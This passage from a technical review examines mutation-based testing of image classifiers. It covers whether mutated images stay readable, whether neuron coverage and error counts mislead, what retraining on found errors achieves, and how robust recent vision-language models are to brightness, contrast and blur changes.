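None of these studies reports a separate result for contrast, brightness or blur changes confined to one region. DeepHunter mutates whole images, and the students in Wang and colleagues' study rated an ordinary contrast change to the whole picture. Shen and colleagues use "local" to describe how each distortion acts at a given point, and they did not confine any distortion to a chosen part of the picture.

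The human check of DeepXplore's images comes closest to testing local mutations, because two of the tool's three effects alter patches or small squares. But one of those two fills a patch with random pixels, and Riccio and Tonella report a single figure for all three effects, so the results for local changes can't be separated. Demir and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Duan and colleagues report no human check of the labels for the tools that change brightness, contrast or blur by region. People did judge XMutant's digits, but those mutations bend the strokes instead of changing contrast, brightness or blur.

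A limit on Δ for the whole image can miss a single ruined region, as an average SSIM score can. If a photograph's detail is spread evenly and a mutation destroys one ninth of it, Δ rises to only about 0.11, far below a limit of 0.7. Raising the contrast elsewhere might hide the loss, because VIF counts some changes as improvements. Calculating Δ inside the region would avoid this, but the human curves come from pictures with the same distortion everywhere, so a tester would be guessing that the curves still apply.

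For most photographs, that guess is probably conservative. If people can recognise an object when the whole picture is blurred, they should usually recognise it when the same blur covers only one ninth of the picture. The guess is riskier for digits. An 8 dimmed evenly from 255 to 100 is still clearly an 8, but if a tester dims only the left side, the brighter right side stands out and some people may read a 3.

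## Do the errors found say anything useful about the classifier?

An error on a readable, correctly labelled image shows only that the classifier gets that image wrong. Testers usually want to know more, such as how thoroughly they have tested the network, how many separate weaknesses it has and whether retraining would fix them. The usual measures are coverage and the number of error-triggering images, but both can mislead.

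### How a broken image can raise both scores

In an ordinary program, a check at the start usually rejects invalid input, so that input exercises only the checking code. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, point out that a neural network has no separate checking code. The same neurons process a clear digit and a grey smear, so the smear can raise coverage and also be counted as an error.

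One study used three tools to generate tests for eight networks that classify images of handwritten digits or house numbers. DeepXplore changed the lighting of the whole image, covered a patch or altered small squares. DLFuzz added slight noise, and DeepConcolic computed inputs that would activate chosen neurons. On average, the study's automatic check marked 42% of the tests as invalid.

In one example, Dola and colleagues took the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid tests that DeepXplore made for LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons. The valid tests covered 69.2% of the neurons and the invalid ones 67.3%, but together they covered 80.8%. A tester who didn't separate the two groups would report the higher figure. But the combined set is twice as large, and Dola and colleagues don't report how much coverage another 100 valid tests would have added.

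They also found that invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. However, a third of all the comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which produced no valid tests, so the invalid tests' coverage was bound to be at least as high. Excluding those comparisons, the figure is just under 60%. The valid and invalid groups also differed in size. On one digit network, fewer than 1% of DLFuzz's tests were invalid, and these reached only 1.6% of the k-multisection targets, compared with 47.5% for the valid tests.

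### Invalid or just unfamiliar?

The automatic check was DAIV, which rejected most of DeepXplore's readable digits in Riccio and Tonella's human study. The 42% is therefore better read as the share of tests that look unlike the training images than as the share people would fail to recognise.

DeepXplore's results for separate effects fit this reading. On handwritten digits, the validator rejected more than 90% of the images with a covered patch but less than 1% of those with altered small squares. A patch of random pixels is unlike anything in MNIST, but the digit next to it may still be clear.

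The study shows that unfamiliar images can reach neurons that other tests miss. This is expected for neuron boundary coverage, which counts outputs outside the training range. It is unclear how much truly unreadable images inflate coverage.

Dola and colleagues then changed DeepXplore so that it also aimed for a good score from the validator. The modified version produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as the original for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers.

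### Is neuron coverage a good guide?

Even with valid images, higher neuron coverage may not mean a better test. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* summarises several earlier studies that questioned this link. Zenan Li and others found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its images that the network misclassified. Dong and others compared 100 networks and found that those with high coverage were not necessarily more robust. They measured robustness only against deliberate attacks, so their result is weak evidence about brightness or blur. Harel-Canada and others found that fuzzing for neuron coverage produced fewer useful tests.

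*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* accepts much of this criticism but attributes the problem to the older criteria treating each neuron separately. Suppose a layer has two neurons, which output (0, 0) and (1, 1) on one pair of test images and (0, 1) and (1, 0) on another. The neurons rise together in the first pair, while one rises as the other falls in the second. Any criterion that measures each neuron separately gives both pairs the same score, because each neuron outputs one 0 and one 1 on each pair.

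NeuraL Coverage, or NLC, is a criterion that treats a whole layer as the unit and measures how its outputs are distributed, including how neurons vary together. The paper that proposes it reports that NLC tracks the diversity of a test set and leads a fuzzer to more varied errors. Measuring the whole layer answers the objection that neurons don't work independently, but a broken image can also produce an unusual pattern across a layer.

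### Hundreds of errors from one weakness

Yuan, Wang and Su (2024), in *See the Forest, not Trees*, argue that the number of error-triggering images is a poor measure of how many weaknesses a tester has found. If darkening the top of the digit 9 by 40 grey levels makes the network classify it as a 4, darkening it by 41 or 42 probably does too. A fuzzer can collect hundreds of such images without revealing a new weakness.

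One way to count a classifier's errors is by erroneous property rather than by image. A property is whatever a transformation changes, such as brightness. If at least one change in brightness causes an error, brightness counts as one erroneous property, no matter how many images show the error.

For each of eight networks, they prepared 1,988 transformations that could all cause errors. Some changed the contrast, brightness or blur of the whole image. Most of the others were edits by a generative network, some of them local, such as opening an animal's mouth. When they gave the coverage-guided fuzzers more transformations, the number of errors did not rise, and at first it fell. Even after 10,000 rounds, the fuzzers had not found all the erroneous properties.

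The fuzzers kept returning to transformations that had already worked. For example, images that had built up lighting changes helped little in finding errors caused by rotation. NLC, which Yuan and Wang had proposed earlier with Pang, was among the best guides for finding errors, but searches guided by it were also badly affected and tended to run out of seeds after 4,000 to 6,000 rounds.

To solve this, they stopped using a transformation once it had caused an error. In most cases the fuzzer then found every erroneous property in fewer than two rounds per property.

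Counted by type of mutation, the 547 errors that Li and colleagues' many-objective method found in VGG16 are at most three distinct errors, one each for contrast, brightness and blur. Counting each mutation separately in each cell of a three-by-three grid would give up to 27. But the upper left cell may contain sky in one photograph and a bird's head in the next, so brightening it does not test the same property each time.

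Counting erroneous properties also doesn't show how often each one fails. Yuan and colleagues measured this separately by applying each transformation at random. For ResNet, the failure rate ranged from 1.5% for the least harmful transformation to 76% for the most harmful, although each counts as one erroneous property. For local mutations, a table of failure rates by operator, region and strength would be more informative than either count.

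### Which class turns into which?

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models*, count errors by fault type, defined as a pair of true and predicted labels. All 3s misread as 5s belong to one type, and ten classes allow 90 types. Their tool, SUNTest, prioritises mutations that strongly activate neurons associated with past mistakes and that produce images unlike the errors already found. It also prioritises operators that have recently revealed new fault types.

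They compared it with three tools that make small pixel-level changes. These are the average results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Tool | Error-triggering images | Fault types |
|---|---|---|
| SUNTest | 934 | 412 |
| RobOT | 917 | 210 |
| DLFuzz | 846 | 377 |
| ADAPT | 803 | 301 |

RobOT found 71 more errors than DLFuzz but 167 fewer fault types. When RobOT started from images that the network was least sure about instead of random ones, it also found more errors (996, up from 883) but fewer fault types (158, down from 240).

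Fault types do not match causes one to one. If a network tends to classify any digit with a grey square behind it as an 8, that one weakness can produce nine fault types, one for each other digit. Blur that closes the gaps in a 3 and a grey square beside the 3 might also both lead the network to classify it as an 8, and these two causes would count as one type.

Unreadable images can also add fault types, and Guo and colleagues did not have anyone check the images. SUNTest changed its digits much more than DLFuzz did, with a Fréchet Inception Distance from the originals of 53, compared with 4 for DLFuzz. SUNTest applies brightness changes, three kinds of blur, noise, rotation and translation to the whole image, and has no contrast operator. Some of its lead may come from this wider set of operators rather than its search method.

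Guo and colleagues conclude from the same experiments that NLC is correlated with the diversity of fault types, because the four tools rank in the same order on both measures overall. The results for individual networks are less consistent. On a small CIFAR10 network, SUNTest's images scored 18,667 on NLC and DLFuzz's scored 21, but DLFuzz found slightly more fault types (71.4 against 70.8). On the CIFAR100 ResNet, DLFuzz had the higher NLC score and SUNTest found more types.

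### What retraining gains

An error is more useful if it helps the tester improve the network. Guo and colleagues added each tool's images to the original training set and trained each network for five more epochs (passes through the data). With SUNTest's images, average accuracy rose by 7 to 22 percentage points, depending on the network.

Those averages come from five test sets that contained between 20% and 100% adversarial images, so they don't measure how much accuracy improved on ordinary images. On the set with the most ordinary images (80%), SUNTest's images raised accuracy less than DLFuzz's on five of the eight networks. For VGG19 on CIFAR100, the gain was 1.7 points with SUNTest's images and 4.5 points with DLFuzz's.

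SUNTest's images may have made that network worse on ordinary pictures. The network's accuracy rose by 22.0 points on adversarial images. If it rose by the same amount on the adversarial fifth of the mixed set, that would have added 4.4 points to accuracy on the whole set. The total gain was only 1.7 points, which implies a loss of about 3.4 points on the ordinary images. The other mixtures give losses of 2.6 to 3.6 points. These estimates are rough, because the same calculation for LeNet-5 gives an accuracy above 100%.

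The extra training may also explain some of the improvement. One MNIST network started at 91% accuracy, which is low for MNIST. ADAPT found an average of only 70 error-triggering images for it and SUNTest found 628, but the average gains were almost the same, at 20.7 and 22.0 points. Guo and colleagues report no results for a network trained for five more epochs on the original images alone, which would have separated the effect of the extra training from that of the added images.

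Retraining can also fix one weakness while worsening another. Yuan and colleagues retrained their eight networks on all the errors found, then measured each network's failure rate for each transformation. The highest rate rose in seven of the networks, and its average across all eight went from 81.2% to 93.0%.

They attribute this to an imbalance in the training images. If a fuzzer finds 500 errors by brightening and 20 by blurring, the blurred images make up only 4% of the added examples, and retraining mostly corrects the response to brightness. They gave each transformation equal weight by averaging its training loss separately and then adding the averages. This lowered the highest failure rate to 62.3% on average without reducing accuracy on ordinary test images.

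They also say that standard retraining made the networks "more fragile" to about 30% of the transformations, meaning that training loss was higher for those transformations. They acknowledge that the failure rate did not always rise when the loss did.

None of these retraining experiments used contrast, brightness or blur confined to a region. In the ResNet-50 experiment described earlier, retraining on DeepSmartFuzzer's regional mutations lowered ImageNet accuracy.

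### Retraining with and without coverage

*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* tested whether coverage helps to choose images for retraining. The researchers trained the YOLOv3 network to draw boxes around people in crowds, using 10,000 photographs, and kept another 5,000 for finding errors.

The mutations darkened, faded, blurred or sharpened whole images, or flipped, shifted, scaled or cropped them. A mutated image counted as an error if the network's precision fell to 60% or less of its original value, or to 30% or less in a stricter version. In some runs, the image also had to raise coverage.

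The researchers give improvements relative to the original network. Converted to average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, the results are:

| Test images | Before retraining | Errors had to raise coverage | Coverage ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 43.5 | 54.9 | 54.7 |
| Corrupted by noise, blur, weather and so on | 25.3 | 34.6 | 35.3 |
| Adversarial | 28.7 | 46.0 | 46.9 |

Requiring higher coverage made almost no difference. Only two of these networks were retrained without the coverage requirement, and their scores on adversarial images differed by about 3 points, so the experiment could not have detected a small benefit. Still, these results give a tester no reason to do the extra calculation.

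The large improvement on unaltered images probably comes partly from new data. Whenever a mutated photograph caused an error, the researchers added both that photograph and its original to the training set, so the retrained networks learned from labelled photographs the first network had never seen. Without a network retrained on the originals without their mutated versions, we can't tell how much the mutations contributed.

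The fuzzing also had a looser limit on mutation strength than DeepHunter's. In a second stage, the researchers mutated the error-triggering images again and measured the new changes against these already altered images instead of the originals.

### Do newer models still fail on these changes?

Most experiments with local mutations used LeNet, a design from the 1990s, or VGG, from 2014. Recent vision-language models are robust to many changes in brightness and contrast, but some kinds of blur still cause errors.

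Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 models with downloadable weights, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. They applied 49 kinds of alteration to whole images and asked multiple-choice questions about them. Averaged over the nine models in their main comparison, accuracy on the more visual of two question sets fell by these amounts:

| Change | Loss of accuracy (points) |
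|---|---|
| Automatic contrast adjustment | 0.0 |
| Severe darkening | 1.6 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 |

The models could answer many of the questions without seeing the picture, so these losses understate the damage. Removing the images lowered scores by 46.7 points. Mild glass blur therefore removed about 17% of the benefit of having a picture, and severe darkening only about 3%.

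Glass blur scrambles nearby pixels, as frosted glass does, unlike the box and Gaussian blurs that local fuzzers use. Saxena and colleagues suggest that models which process images in small patches perform worse when a change disturbs the structure inside each patch. Only three of the 42 adjustable alterations did more harm at their most severe setting than the flip, and one of them was zoom blur. Severe Gaussian blur and contrast changes thus each caused a drop of less than 10.3 points. So did masks that covered part of the picture, which are the closest the study comes to local mutation.

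Mild glass blur did more damage than medium or severe glass blur. A tester who assumes the strongest permitted mutation is always the hardest test could miss such errors.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also found vision-language models fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their huge training sets contain similar pictures. Noise, snow, and blur from motion or poor focus affected them more. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 84 CLIP models by Tu and others, which found that sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the design of the image-processing network.

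Answering questions about a picture is a different task from choosing one of 1,000 classes, so these figures don't give the error rate of a current classifier. But they suggest that mild brightness changes will find fewer errors in newer models than they did in LeNet. Testers may be tempted to use stronger mutations as a result, and these are more likely to lose the label.
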